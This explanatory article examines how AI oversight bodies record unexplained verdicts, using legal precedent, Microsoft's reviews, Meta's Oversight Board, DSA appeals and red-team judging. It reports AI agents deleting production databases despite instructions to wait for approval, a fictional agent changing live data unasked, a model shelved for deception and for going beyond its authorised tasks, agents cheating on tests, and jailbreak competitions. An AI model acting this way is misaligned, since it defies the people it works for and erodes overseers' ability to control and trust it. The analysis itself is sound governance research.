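# Verdicts without stated principles when oversight bodies rule on AI conduct

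## What counts as a verdict without a stated principle

Oversight bodies for artificial intelligence (AI) issue verdicts, which are findings that a given act, output or system is acceptable or not. Some of these bodies are review boards inside the companies that build the systems. Others hear appeals from users, judge the results of deliberate attacks on a model, or investigate accidents. A verdict is unexplained when the body publishes or files it without a rule or reasons that would justify it. Judges and juries have long issued rulings without explanation, and legal scholars have worked out in some detail how useful such a ruling is to the next person who needs one. Hardly anyone has studied the question for AI panels, so most of the vocabulary comes from law. Legal terms have to be applied with care, because courts have duties to publish and to follow their own past decisions that a company's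 panel usually lacks.

In an invented case, a company uses an AI agent, a model that can run commands as well as write text, to maintain its billing software. An engineer asks the agent why a monthly report shows the wrong totals. The agent traces the fault to 4,000 duplicate customer records in the live database, which customers are using at the time. It merges them without asking anyone, and this corrects the report. The agent's credentials allowed the change, nobody had told it to leave the database alone, there was a backup from an hour earlier, and the company lost no data. The engineer notices the change the next morning. A panel of three then reviews the log and records only the word "acceptable" as its decision.

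In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, an agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when a team makes no changes to its software, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and its backups in nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours. The agent had reportedly acted without permission, but the firm that hosted the database later said it had restored the data, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. A one-word verdict on either incident would not show whether it was based on the lack of permission or on whether the damage could be reversed.

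### Four grades of explanation

The panel in the invented case could have recorded the same decision more fully.

| Grade | What the panel writes | What a reader can predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result only | "Acceptable." | An identical case should come out the same way |
| Result with facts | "The agent merged 4,000 records in the live database without approval. Its credentials allowed this and a recent backup existed. Acceptable." | A case that matches on the listed facts should come out the same way |
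| Result with a reason | "Acceptable, because the company could have undone the change from the backup." | Reversibility will count in an agent's favour, by an unknown amount |
| Result with a rule | "An agent may change live data without asking if its credentials allow the change and the company can fully undo it. Acceptable." | Any case that meets both conditions should come out as acceptable |

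The bare result gives very little guidance. Five facts in the log favour the agent: its credentials, the lack of any instruction against the change, the backup, the absence of loss, and the successful repair. The panel may have required any combination of these, which leaves 32 possible rules, from one that requires all five to one that requires none. If the next agent does the same thing without a backup, half of these rules would still clear it, and the word "acceptable" doesn't show whether the panel's rule is one of them. Even this count depends on having the log, since a reader who sees only the published word cannot tell that the case concerned a database.

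Listing the facts helps somewhat. Schauer (2009) points out in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* that readers of a court opinion can fairly infer that most of the facts a judge chose to state were material, though some, such as names and dates, only identify the case. By the same inference, a reader of the panel's fuller record would guess that the credentials and the backup were material, and would probably ignore the figure of 4,000. But the reader would still be guessing. The panel also noted that nobody approved the change, and it might have considered this a fault that the other facts outweighed or an irrelevant detail.

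Better logging would not close that gap. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) proposes that an agent's records are adequate evidence on a question if some procedure could reliably recover the true answer from their content. This test applies to yes-or-no findings about particular events, such as what authority an action ran under. The events alone can't determine whether the merge was acceptable, because that also requires a standard. A panel with perfect logs could prove that no human approved the merge, but a reader would still not know whether approval mattered.

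A reason is a consideration that the body says supported its verdict in the case at hand, and even a modest reason applies beyond that case. In Schauer's example, a man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. Likewise, a panel that cites the backup tells every developer that reversibility counts. Schauer compares this commitment to a promise because people will reasonably rely on it, but other reasons can outweigh it. In the PocketOS case, the host did restore the data, so the panel's reason applies to some extent. But the platform was down for 30 hours first, and no one can tell from the panel's sentence how much reversibility weighs against an outage like that.

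Some bodies also do not keep to the reasons they give. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court invalidated racially restrictive property covenants on the ground that private discrimination becomes state action when courts enforce it. Schauer notes that the Court was later unwilling to apply that reasoning to every will, contract or trespass claim a court might enforce.

A principle is a general rule that decides this case and others like it. Principles are hard to distinguish from reasons, and Schauer holds that a court giving a reason in effect announces a rule. The practical difference is that readers can learn from a rule which conditions are enough. Under the panel's rule, an agent with valid credentials may make a change that the company can undo, whoever built the agent and whatever it was repairing. The rule doesn't cover an agent that fails one of these conditions,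 because the panel wrote "if" rather than "only if".

Stated rules also leave some cases unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* discusses a person who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposing snail inside. The court held the manufacturer liable, but a later court could describe the product as a beverage, a consumable or an article for human use, and the ruling would cover a different range of cases under each description. Likewise, "live data" in the panel's rule may or may not include the settings of a running server.

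How much the ruling constrains the next panel depends on whether its members treat it as a precedent, a past decision that later decision-makers must follow or give weight to. If they do, they may still distinguish it, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common-law court that distinguishes an earlier ruling must keep its conditions, may add another, and must end up with a ruling that still supports the earlier result. Suppose the agent's credentials in the Replit incident had allowed the deletion and the company could have undone all of it. The panel's rule would then clear the agent. A later panel could add a third condition, that nobody had told the agent to wait for approval, and the narrower rule would still clear the billing agent, which had no such instruction. A panel that inherits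 only the verdict "acceptable" has no conditions to keep, so it can treat almost any difference between the cases as decisive.

The same entry divides a typical judgment into the facts, the issue, the reasoning, the ruling and the result. The issue is the easiest to forget, and none of the four records in the table contains it. The panel may have asked whether the agent broke company policy, whether the company should keep running the agent, or whether anyone needed to repair the data. "Acceptable" would be a sensible answer to any of these questions, but its meaning would depend on which one the panel asked.

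### Why the principle is missing

Outsiders can't tell what lies behind an unexplained verdict. The panel may have had no principle, and its members may have voted the same way because one liked the backup, another relied on the credentials, and a third saw that nothing had gone wrong. The members may also have shared a principle that nobody wrote down, or one recorded in a memo that the company keeps private.

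For some years, the U.S. Supreme Court decided obscenity cases without a principle it could state as a body, though individual justices had their own. In *Aday v. United States* (1967), the Court reversed the judgment below and cited one earlier case, *Redrup v. New York*, without further explanation. Two justices noted that they would have sent the case back for reconsideration in light of a different precedent, one would have affirmed, and another supported the reversal on a separate basis. Dissenting in a 1973 case, Justice Brennan counted at least 31 cases that the Court had decided this way.

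Unwritten principles are more routine. A trial judge who answers an objection with "sustained" can usually cite a rule of evidence if asked, but Schauer argues that trials would come to a standstill if judges had to explain every such ruling. Nobody outside a jury can tell whether its members shared a principle, because courts do not ask jurors for their reasons and do not inquire into them without credible grounds to suspect misconduct.

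The main American authority on principles that a body wrote but kept private is the U.S. Supreme Court's *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co* (1975). The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) hears disputes over unfair labor practices, but only after its General Counsel decides to file a complaint. Staff wrote internal memoranda explaining these decisions, and Sears requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The Court ordered the agency to disclose the memoranda that explained decisions not to file, calling them the kind of agency law that Congress did not want kept secret. The NLRB now publishes its memos directing staff to dismiss charges, and cites the ruling as the reason. But the Court held that the agency did not have to write new explanations. Where a memorandum referred only to the "circumstances of the case", staff did not have to say what they were.

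Disclosure therefore helps only if the principle was written down and kept secret. For anyone who wants the database panel's principle, it helps to know first which situation applies. If there is a memo, the company can release it. Members who shared an unwritten rule can write it down while they still remember it. Members who had no common rule can only make one up afterward, and it may be good guidance for the next case but a false account of this one. Schauer suspects that many judicial opinions are like this, with judges assembling legal support for results they reached on other grounds.

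A private principle is also a problem because insiders can apply it to people who have never seen it. Under the *Administrative Procedure Act*, a federal agency may use an opinion as precedent against a private party only if the agency has indexed and published the opinion or the party had timely notice of its terms. Neither that restriction nor the duty to disclose in *Sears* applies to a private company's review panel.

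### Why clearances need separate attention

A clearance is a verdict that the conduct or system is acceptable or may go ahead. Closing a file without deciding anything is not a clearance, though it is often mistaken for one. When the Supreme Court refuses to hear a case, newspapers report the refusal as approval of the lower court's decision. Schauer says this inference is impermissible within the legal system. A panel that never opened the database log would leave the agent running, just as the verdict "acceptable" did.

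A party that wins a clearance has no reason to appeal. In the invented case, the agent's developer is content, and the customers whose records the agent merged will probably never hear of it. If the panel had written "unacceptable", the developer would have immediately asked what to change, and the panel would have had to come up with an answer.

American administrative rules also tend to require reasons for refusals but not for approvals. The U.S. Code generally requires an agency that denies a request to state its grounds briefly, in a provision that does not mention requests the agency grants. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB review of research* (2020), institutional review boards, the committees that vet research on human subjects, must give reasons when they disapprove a study but need only give written notice when they approve one. In the expedited procedure for low-risk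 studies, one experienced reviewer may approve the research alone but cannot disapprove it. A board that later suspends or ends its approval must also state why, under the eCFR's *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*.

Some clearances do have to be explained. After a formal hearing, the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to give findings and reasons whichever way it decides. Explanations are also sometimes given when a clearance goes against someone. When the labor board's regional staff dismiss a charge, the person who filed it receives a brief written explanation and may appeal to the General Counsel. If the General Counsel also declines to file a complaint, the case never goes before the board. This was part of the argument in *Sears*, since the basis for filing a complaint will come out in the litigation that follows, whereas a decision not to file ends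 the matter. An AI panel would face similar pressure to explain a clearance if somebody had standing to complain about it, but the database panel has no such complainant.

Panels have some reason to explain refusals but not clearances. A refusal takes something away from someone, and explaining every routine clearance takes time that a busy panel may not have. This defence is weaker when a wrong clearance would mostly hurt people who took no part in the review, such as the billing company's customers. If AI panels explain only their refusals, people who read their files will eventually get a fair idea of what the panels forbid and why, but learn little about what they allow.

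### Who relies on the ruling later

The next panel will want to know whether its case is like the last one. Developers will want to know whether to build an approval step into their agents. If the panel says "acceptable" and means only that the backup prevented the harm, they may leave the step out. Members of the public mostly cannot watch these decisions as they happen. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that one function of giving reasons in law is that it can partly make up for the public's limited ability to oversee, in real time, those who decide on its behalf.

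Models may learn from the ruling too. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares the role of precedent in law to that of training data in AI, and starts from an old definition of precedent as something that can serve later cases as "an example or rule". A bare verdict can serve only as an example. In a training set it becomes a label, the recorded outcome attached to an example that a model learns or reasons from. A model trained on the database log and the word "acceptable" starts with the same 32 candidate rules as a human reader, but has no panel member to ask.

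## How AI companies' review boards and appeals bodies report their decisions

The database panel is fictional. Real bodies that review AI products and AI-made content usually record more than one word, but how much of the record outsiders can see varies a lot. Microsoft describes a few of its internal reviews each year. Meta's Oversight Board, an appeals body for posts on Facebook and Instagram, publishes its rulings with reasons. European law requires platforms to give reasons to every user whose content they restrict. Only Microsoft's reviewers judge AI systems. Because the others judge what people post, some of it made with AI, their practice shows what an AI panel could publish but is weak evidence of what such panels actually do.

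### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses reviews

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme has reviewed high-impact uses of AI case by case since 2019. A project needs review if its foreseeable use or misuse could have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict people's human rights (Microsoft, *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, 2026). Software that decides which patients get care first would meet the first of these criteria. The programme has handled over 1,900 submissions, more than 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. In the same period, Microsoft put nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features through a more standardized review before release.

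In Microsoft's standardized review, employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and software routes them to the requirements that apply, which were written in advance. Microsoft also bans some uses outright. Projects for which the general requirements may not be enough go to the Sensitive Uses team. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the team's reviews often add requirements beyond the baseline because the cases tend to be "fact-intensive and require bespoke engagement". Verdicts without stated principles are most likely to appear in these reviews.

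Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training page for other organizations, describes an early version of the process. An employee who spots a possible sensitive use reports it through a central tool. A "Responsible AI Champ", a colleague who liaises with the central governance staff, then gathers the facts, assesses the likely effects on individuals and society, and looks for guidance in similar past cases. If there is none, or the case needs more expertise, the Champ takes it to a working group of experts. Senior leadership decides the novel cases with the highest impact.

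The check of past cases has more influence than its place in this list suggests. When a Champ finds earlier guidance that fits, the working group may never see the new case, and the old ruling in effect decides it. The Champ has to rely on the old file to judge whether the two cases are alike. If that file lists facts and safeguards but no principle, the Champ is in much the same position as the reader of the database log.

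The training page gives the example of a law enforcement agency that asked for face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around the building. The working group declined to support its use at traffic stops because neither the technology nor the "broader ecosystem" was mature enough to limit the harm when the system made mistakes. The group called this use premature, which implies that a later panel could decide differently, but Microsoft doesn't give an error rate at which that would happen.

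The working group allowed both prison uses as a proof of concept, on the condition that the customer keep humans in control of the system, train its staff, exchange feedback with Microsoft, and come back before deploying anything beyond the supported scenarios. Microsoft gives a reason for the refusal but does not explain why the prison uses were acceptable. A plausible guess is that a prison is a controlled space with a known population. A note beside the example includes a warning against identifying people in "uncontrolled environments", but Microsoft presents the note as research background and does not say the group relied on it. A Champ who receives a request for face recognition at a hospital entrance would have to decide, with little guidance, whether a hospital is more like a prison or a roadside.

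### What the published case studies contain

The 2026 report has eleven case studies. Three are printed in full, and all three end in a release. They cover the image generators MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, the office agent Copilot Cowork, and the health assistant Copilot Health. Another four studies are online, and four more describe how Microsoft uses AI in its own operations. None of the three printed in full includes a general rule for when a product of its kind may be released, and the chapter gives no count of refusals. Only two of the three involve a Sensitive Uses review, though there were more than 450 such reviews that year.

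The study of Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars for office workers, is typical. Cowork qualified for review because it can act on its own. The reviewers identified risks including inaccurate work, harmful content, and attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. The developers then added safeguards. Cowork must get the user's explicit approval before it sends or modifies content, unless the user's original instructions already gave permission. It has no access beyond the user's own, and it refuses to evaluate individual employees. Microsoft reports that custom tests "showed a higher degree of resistance" to the risks, but gives no score or baseline. Limited access began in late March 2026, and general release followed in June.

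The case study presents the approval safeguard as one of several mitigations in one product, not as a rule for all agents. Such a rule would settle the invented billing case: the agent should have sought approval before merging the records, because the engineer had not asked for any change. Without the rule, a later panel could treat approval as essential or accept a good backup as an adequate substitute, and both readings would fit the record. On the four-grade scale, the case study is a result with facts.

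The Copilot Health study gives some reasons for Microsoft's decisions. Over 250 clinicians tested the product, and in May 2026 Microsoft made it available to selected US users aged 18 and over. Microsoft says it set the age limit so that the first users would match the people it had studied before release. This reason applies beyond this release, since it suggests that Microsoft should do research with teenagers before it opens the product to them. The study has no comparable statement about accuracy, which is probably what a patient would care about most.

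The year before, Microsoft had described Smart Impression, a feature that drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. The Sensitive Uses team issued requirements, and in response the developers turned the feature off by default and kept each draft out of the patient's record until the radiologist signs off. By the end of the public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts as written and almost three quarters with minor edits or none. These numbers are useful, but there is no threshold to compare them with, so a team with a similar tool and a 30 per cent acceptance rate could not tell whether to expect a refusal, or whether the radiologist's signature makes the rate unimportant.

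This process does sometimes produce principles, but later and in other documents. The Sensitive Uses team looks for patterns across its cases, consults researchers and product strategists, and writes what Microsoft calls "early-steer" guidance for technologies that formal policy does not yet cover. In 2024 it drafted such guidance for audio systems, image editing and AI agents. The guidance feeds into formal policy, and the company's internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, now has separate requirements for agents. By the time these were added, agents and related uses accounted for more than 30 per cent of Sensitive Uses cases. Common-law courts also tend to develop rules over many cases, but lawyers can read the cases and argue that a rule doesn't fit them. Outsiders can't make that argument about Microsoft's rules because they see only a handful of its cases.

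Microsoft also records its reasons for some clearances. According to Microsoft, the revised Standard requires a team that deploys another company's AI application to document the remaining risk "along with the rationale for proceeding". For these deployments, the company may already have a written principle, or at least a reason, that it could publish.

### Decisions to release a model

The study of the two image generators describes the tests in detail but says only that assessment teams "reviewed evaluation and risk mitigation results" at every release checkpoint. It doesn't say what the teams decided or why, so readers have to infer from the product's release that the teams cleared it.

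The findings on MAI-Image-2 come closer to a reasoned decision. Reviewers checked more than 2,000 generated images by hand and found very few that might be harmful. These were sporadic and ambiguous, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. The safety system blocked all sexualized or exploitative content involving children. Microsoft therefore assessed the model's risk as low and consistent with that of MAI-Image-1, and kept the existing safeguards.

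Image-2 was cleared partly because it was no worse than Image-1, which had already been cleared. A team with a third model could use the same reasoning. If each model is compared only with the one before it, risk could rise a little with every release, and after ten releases no panel would have approved the total increase. To prevent this, somebody has to state what made the first model acceptable. The record of Image-1 does so in part. When testers found that the model might add children to scenes that only implied them, such as people jumping on a trampoline, the team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would also block some harmless images, because of the heightened risk to children. That reason could apply to other cases, though it does not set a limit on how many harmless images a filter may block.

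Microsoft also makes the decision in stages. Its general-purpose model MAI-Thinking-1 went first to a private group of customers, and the public preview followed in August 2026. Clearance for a private group is narrower than clearance for everyone, so a later team that cites a clearance should say which one it means. In another case study, on a web agent that answers customers' questions, developers halt deployment if the agent misses its "quality bars". This rule has a condition and a consequence, but Microsoft does not publish the bars.

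In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

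This counts as a result with a reason. Other developers can conclude that deception and overstepping weigh against release at OpenAI, but not how much of either is too much. The "company standards" may well specify this internally. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it presumably judged that the model met the standards. The threshold lies somewhere between the shelved model and the released one, but an outsider would need the test results for both, and the standard itself, to locate it.

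### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board has much stronger duties to explain itself. Meta funds it through a trust, and its members decide whether Meta's handling of individual posts was consistent with the company's policies and values. Its charter (Oversight Board, 2023) requires the Board to include a plain-language explanation of its rationale in each final decision and to publish the decision in a database. Meta must carry out the ruling on the post unless doing so could break the law.

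Cases reach the Oversight Board from users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals, or from Meta itself. The Board accepts only some, looking for those most likely to guide future decisions. Under its bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), a standard case goes to a panel of five, with at least one member from the region the post mainly affects. The panel receives a statement from the user, a history of the case, Meta's policy rationale, and any further information it requested. It drafts a decision with its rationale and any dissenting views. The whole Board then reviews the draft, and a majority can send the case to a new panel.

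Under the charter, past rulings have "precedential value", and panels are to treat them as "highly persuasive" when the facts, policies or other factors are substantially similar. That is weaker than binding precedent, and the charter has no test for similarity. The bylaws don't list earlier decisions among the case file materials, so staff or panel members have to bring them in. They evidently do, because the Board's full decisions often cite earlier ones.

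Not every ruling gets this treatment. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* distinguishes standard decisions from expedited decisions, which deal with urgent situations, and from summary decisions, which the Board issues when Meta changes its mind after the Board has picked the case. Two of the Board's 2026 decisions about posts that users reported as AI-generated show how different the results are. *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* is a standard decision, and *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* is a summary decision.

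| | Sexualized video (standard) | Man with the devil (summary) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's position at the time | The post should stay up, for adults only | The post broke the rules, and Meta had removed it |
| Who approved the ruling | A panel, after review by the whole Board | A panel alone |
| Public comments | 13 | None |
| Ground for the result | The post met all three conditions of Meta's rule on non-consensual intimate imagery | Meta's own finding that the post used a harmful stereotype |
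| General rule | AI-generated impersonation is non-consensual by default | None |
| Weight in later cases | Highly persuasive if similar | No precedential value |

The Oversight Board announced its decision on the video on 23 June 2026, according to MLex's *Meta must bolster moderation of deepfakes of non-public figures, Oversight Board says* (2026). The eight-second video showed a woman adjusting her dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. A user told the Board that it impersonated a friend who had closed her account. Meta's rule applies only if the image is non-commercial and private, the person is nearly nude or in a sexual pose, and there is some sign that the person did not consent. Meta saw no such sign, since the woman herself had not reported the post, and it had no indication that she was a real person. The Board answered that this kind of impersonation is non-consensual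 by default.

The decision also gives a later panel some idea of where the rule stops. If nothing around the post points to a real person, and the user has disclosed that AI made the image, a moderator may conclude that it impersonates nobody. The Board also explained why lesser measures would not be enough. A label would only tell viewers that the video was fake, while the harm comes from people seeing and sharing it. This argument would apply equally to a still image but not to a fake video that was harmful only because people believed it, so a later panel could tell the two situations apart without guessing.

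Even so, the principle has less force than the result. Meta had to remove the video, but the new rule for its moderators is only a recommendation, which Meta can decline. In a 2024 decision on explicit AI images of female public figures, the Board had made a broader recommendation, that Meta treat AI generation or manipulation of sexual content as a sign of non-consent in itself. Meta did not adopt it. In 2026 the Oversight Board still preferred the broader version but asked for the narrower one, limited to impersonation, "at the very least". The principle became narrower because Meta had not adopted it, not because a later panel had distinguished the earlier ruling. Meta's own account, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), reports that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025. A response does not necessarily mean adoption, and the Oversight Board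 counted 73 recommendations still in progress in May 2026.

Meta applies only the result of a ruling to other posts. After a ruling in September 2026, Meta promised in *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) to comply within seven days and to act on identical content in the same context where technically possible. This commitment matches the lowest of the four grades.

The ruling in the summary decision is two sentences long. The Board overturned Meta's original decision and acknowledged that Meta had corrected its error. The rest of the document gives the facts and Meta's explanation that the post accused Jewish people of blackmailing politicians and media figures and of enabling evil forces. Those claims were in the caption. A panel that later received the same picture without a caption could not tell from the decision whether the picture alone would have led to the same ruling,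 or whether it mattered that AI might have made it.

The Oversight Board gives its summary decisions no precedential value, which keeps later panels from relying on them too heavily. This seems sensible, since Meta had already conceded and nobody had argued the other side. The drawback is that these decisions can cover many posts. One summary decision in the Board's 2026 list decides five cases, all about slurs that users had posted in a self-referential or positive way. Moderators plainly find such posts hard to judge, and a rule would help them.

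A standard paragraph at the top of summary decisions excludes them from precedent, and the legal basis for this is also a little odd. The charter gives precedential value to "any prior board decisions" without exception, and it prevails over the bylaws where the two conflict. The bylaws' section on summary decisions leaves the procedure to the Board's co-chairs and does not mention precedent. Even for standard decisions, the Board notes that the short case summary has no precedential value, so anyone who wants to rely on a ruling needs the full text.

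Another ruling from September 2026 shows why the stated ground matters. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board found that a deepfake of a local politician should come down because it contained hate speech against refugees. On that ground, a genuine recording of the same words could also be removed. Someone who knew only the result might think the Board had prohibited political deepfakes.

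### Reasons under the Digital Services Act

The Oversight Board explains its decisions in a small number of chosen cases, while the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires reasons in routine ones. Chu (2026), in *The Role of Quasi Judicial Oversight*, compares the two as responses to public distrust of platforms' decisions and of the opaque systems behind them. Article 17 of the DSA, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a hosting service to give affected users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts their content as illegal or contrary to its terms. Restrictions include removing a post or showing it to fewer people. Online platforms must also send these statements to a public database, which is machine-readable according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

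Article 17 requires a statement of reasons only when a platform imposes a restriction. A platform that reviews a reported post and leaves it up does not have to give one under the article, even though the person who reported the post may be the one who most wants an explanation. The article also concerns content that users provide, so it would not apply to a company's verdict on its own AI agent's behavior.

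Users can challenge a platform's decision to remove content or leave it up by going to a certified dispute body outside the courts. Appeals Centre Europe is one such body, and it covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. It asks the platform for the disputed content, checks whether the platform followed its own policies, and sends both sides a non-binding decision. If the platform does not provide the content within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour.

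Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. The Centre ruled by default in 7,378 of them, or 72 per cent. It reviewed the content in the other 2,907 and overturned the platform in 1,714, or 59 per cent. Together, 88 per cent of decisions favoured users, but most of those show only that a platform failed to send a file. The Centre reports the two groups separately, which helps readers avoid mistaking defaults for findings that the platform was wrong.

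Account suspensions are the extreme case. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them, but platforms supplied enough content for fewer than 150 decisions. It overturned the platform in about a third of those. Because platforms need not follow the rulings, a user who wins by default may still have no account and no finding on whether the suspension was justified.

When the Centre does see the content, its published examples usually give a reason. It upheld TikTok's suspension of a user who had praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment, because the post promoted or incited violence. It overturned Meta's removal of a Czech photographer's nude picture, because the photographer had blurred the nipples as Meta's rules require, and it recommended limiting the photo to adults. In these cases the platform supplies the rule and the Centre only has to apply it, so a short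 explanation tells readers more. An AI panel with no written policy to apply would also have to supply the rule.

Appeals Centre Europe reports most of its work as rates. It disagreed with platforms in 70 per cent of the cases where they had left up content that users reported as hate speech, and in 65 per cent of the cases where they had removed content under their rules on restricted goods. A platform can use these figures to decide which policies to re-examine, but not to learn what its moderators misunderstood. The figures also aren't error rates for moderation as a whole, because they cover only decisions that users cared enough to dispute.

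### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to publish less than they record. Microsoft says that nearly 30 per cent of the past year's Sensitive Uses cases concerned custom products for particular customers, and that about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences. A full case file could expose a hospital's plans or its patients' data. Publishing the review of an unreleased product would reveal the product to competitors, and a detailed account of which prompts got past a filter would show attackers how to do the same. The Oversight Board, which has far fewer commercial secrets to protect, still deliberates in private and withholds the names of panel members for their safety.

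These arguments justify withholding facts much more than withholding principles. Publishing a rule that an agent must get the user's approval before modifying content would not identify a customer or help an attacker much. Microsoft's face recognition example shows that a company can describe a ruling and its reason while calling the customer only "a law enforcement agency".

Exact thresholds are harder to disclose, because if a company published the score at which its filter blocks an image, people could adjust their prompts to stay just below it. The company could still name the factors it considers and keep the number private, as OpenAI in effect did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Some rules are also so specific that publishing them would identify the customer, particularly when only one or two firms would want the product.

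When a company publishes rules without facts, outsiders can't check whether it follows them. One compromise is to show the confidential material to an overseer. When the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish audits of how accurately it enforces its hate speech policy, Meta offered to share the data with the Board in confidence. The Board reported that Meta had not yet shared any of it by the time of the summary decision on the man with the devil.

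## How red-team findings and AI incidents are judged

Readers of Microsoft's case studies depend on Microsoft for the facts, but in red-teaming, where people attack a model to find its failures, outsiders often produce the evidence themselves. A tester submits an output as a failure, and a judge accepts or dismisses it. An accepted report can earn the tester money, lead the developer to fix the model or its documentation, and later become training data. A dismissal usually changes nothing, so in practice it clears the model's behaviour.

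Judges dismiss reports for different reasons. One may doubt the evidence, another may believe it but think the failure is trivial, and a third may hold that the model did what it was supposed to do. Only the third has found the behaviour acceptable. If the file contains only the word "rejected", a later reader can't tell which reason applied.

### The OLMo exercise

In August 2024, 495 people at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the judges' side. The participants filed 200 reports. A panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, which collaborated on OLMo's safety programme, judged them over two days. The Allen Institute was therefore ruling on its own model, although volunteers helped the testers argue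 their cases.

The panel's short written standard required a report to show an important flaw, support it with evidence, and show that it contradicted OLMo's documentation. The main document was the model card, which describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The organizers had deliberately filled the card with claims no model could meet, so testers had plenty to disprove.

Under a standard like this, the verdict depends on what the developer promised as well as on what the model did. One tester, a policy researcher, noticed that the card could be read as supporting legal advice, and showed that OLMo readily gave it and sometimes made things up. The panel responded by changing the card to rule out legal advice. The change warns responsible users, and McGregor and colleagues expect it to prevent some harm. But if another tester had submitted the same output the next day, it would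 no longer have contradicted the card, even though the model had not changed.

The panel returned most reports at the first stage of review because it considered the flaw insignificant. Typically, the tester had shown one example of a kind of failure that the developers already knew about. Language models produce their outputs partly by chance, so a single bad answer may only reflect a known failure rate. The panel wanted evidence that the model failed systematically.

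Many testers had a different idea of what a flaw was. In ordinary computer security, one working example is often enough to prove a vulnerability, and a security engineer at the event was frustrated when the panel refused his. During the first day, the panel introduced a $50 prize for interesting single examples and kept a $500 prize for systematic failures. Testers then began mass-producing jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards by disguising what the user wants, and at the end of the day the panel stopped paying $50 for them. The engineer was frustrated again, but after several conversations with the panel he produced systematic demonstrations and left with $2,350.

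A tester with one successful jailbreak would therefore have received nothing at first, $50 later that day, and nothing the next morning, even though OLMo's behaviour was equally bad each time. Anyone who reuses these verdicts as data would need to know when the panel made each one and which rule it applied.

McGregor and colleagues don't report how many of the 200 submissions the panel accepted. They do report that it paid out $7,400 of a possible $10,000, including a $1,000 bonus to the engineer for the best body of work. If all the other prizes were $50 or $500, the panel paid for between 20 and 110 reports, which is too wide a range to show how often the testers were right.

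Some disagreements would have remained under any prize scheme. Whether an answer was harmful sometimes depended on why the user wanted it, and some depictions of religious figures are illegal in one country and celebrated in another. While processing reports, the panel also discovered that OLMo's safety filter was running in a more permissive setting than expected. Testers couldn't see this, so some of them may have mistaken a setup error for a weakness in the model.

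The panel did give reasons for many dismissals, using standard replies for common problems and more specific ones for reports that got further. Even so, many participants found it hard to work out what an acceptable report looked like. McGregor and colleagues recommend a public list of successful reports, and perhaps unsuccessful ones, as a guide. Such a list would serve as precedent. The engineer learned the standard by talking to the judges, which a tester who submits through a website usually can't do.

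### How the rule changes the rate

The following year, the security company Gray Swan (2025) ran a larger competition with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 specific harmful behaviours, and 62,000 succeeded. The organizers decided what was significant in advance by choosing the 44 behaviours. A judge therefore mainly had to establish whether the behaviour had occurred, whereas the OLMo panel had to decide the significance of each report.

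About 3.4 per cent of attempts succeeded, but the rate would probably have been lower under the OLMo rules of 2024. Many of the 62,000 successes counted in 2025 were probably single examples of familiar weaknesses, which the OLMo panel would have dismissed.

How often AI agents are found to cheat on tests also depends on how cheating is defined, and two government bodies define it differently. UK AISI counts an agent as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The US standards institute, NIST, counts what it calls solution contamination, in which an agent solves a task with information that the designers did not intend it to have and that would be missing in the realistic setting they wanted to imitate. Suppose an agent repairs a piece of software using the official fix, which it found online, and nobody had told it to stay off the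 web. This would be contamination under NIST's definition, but whether it was cheating under AISI's would depend on whether the web was in scope. An agent that ran a forbidden command and gained nothing from it would be cheating under AISI's definition but would not meet NIST's definition of contamination.

Neither definition depends on what the agent was thinking. According to The Decoder, AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions it treated as acceptable. Both cheated under AISI's definition, but a judge who considered intent might treat them differently.

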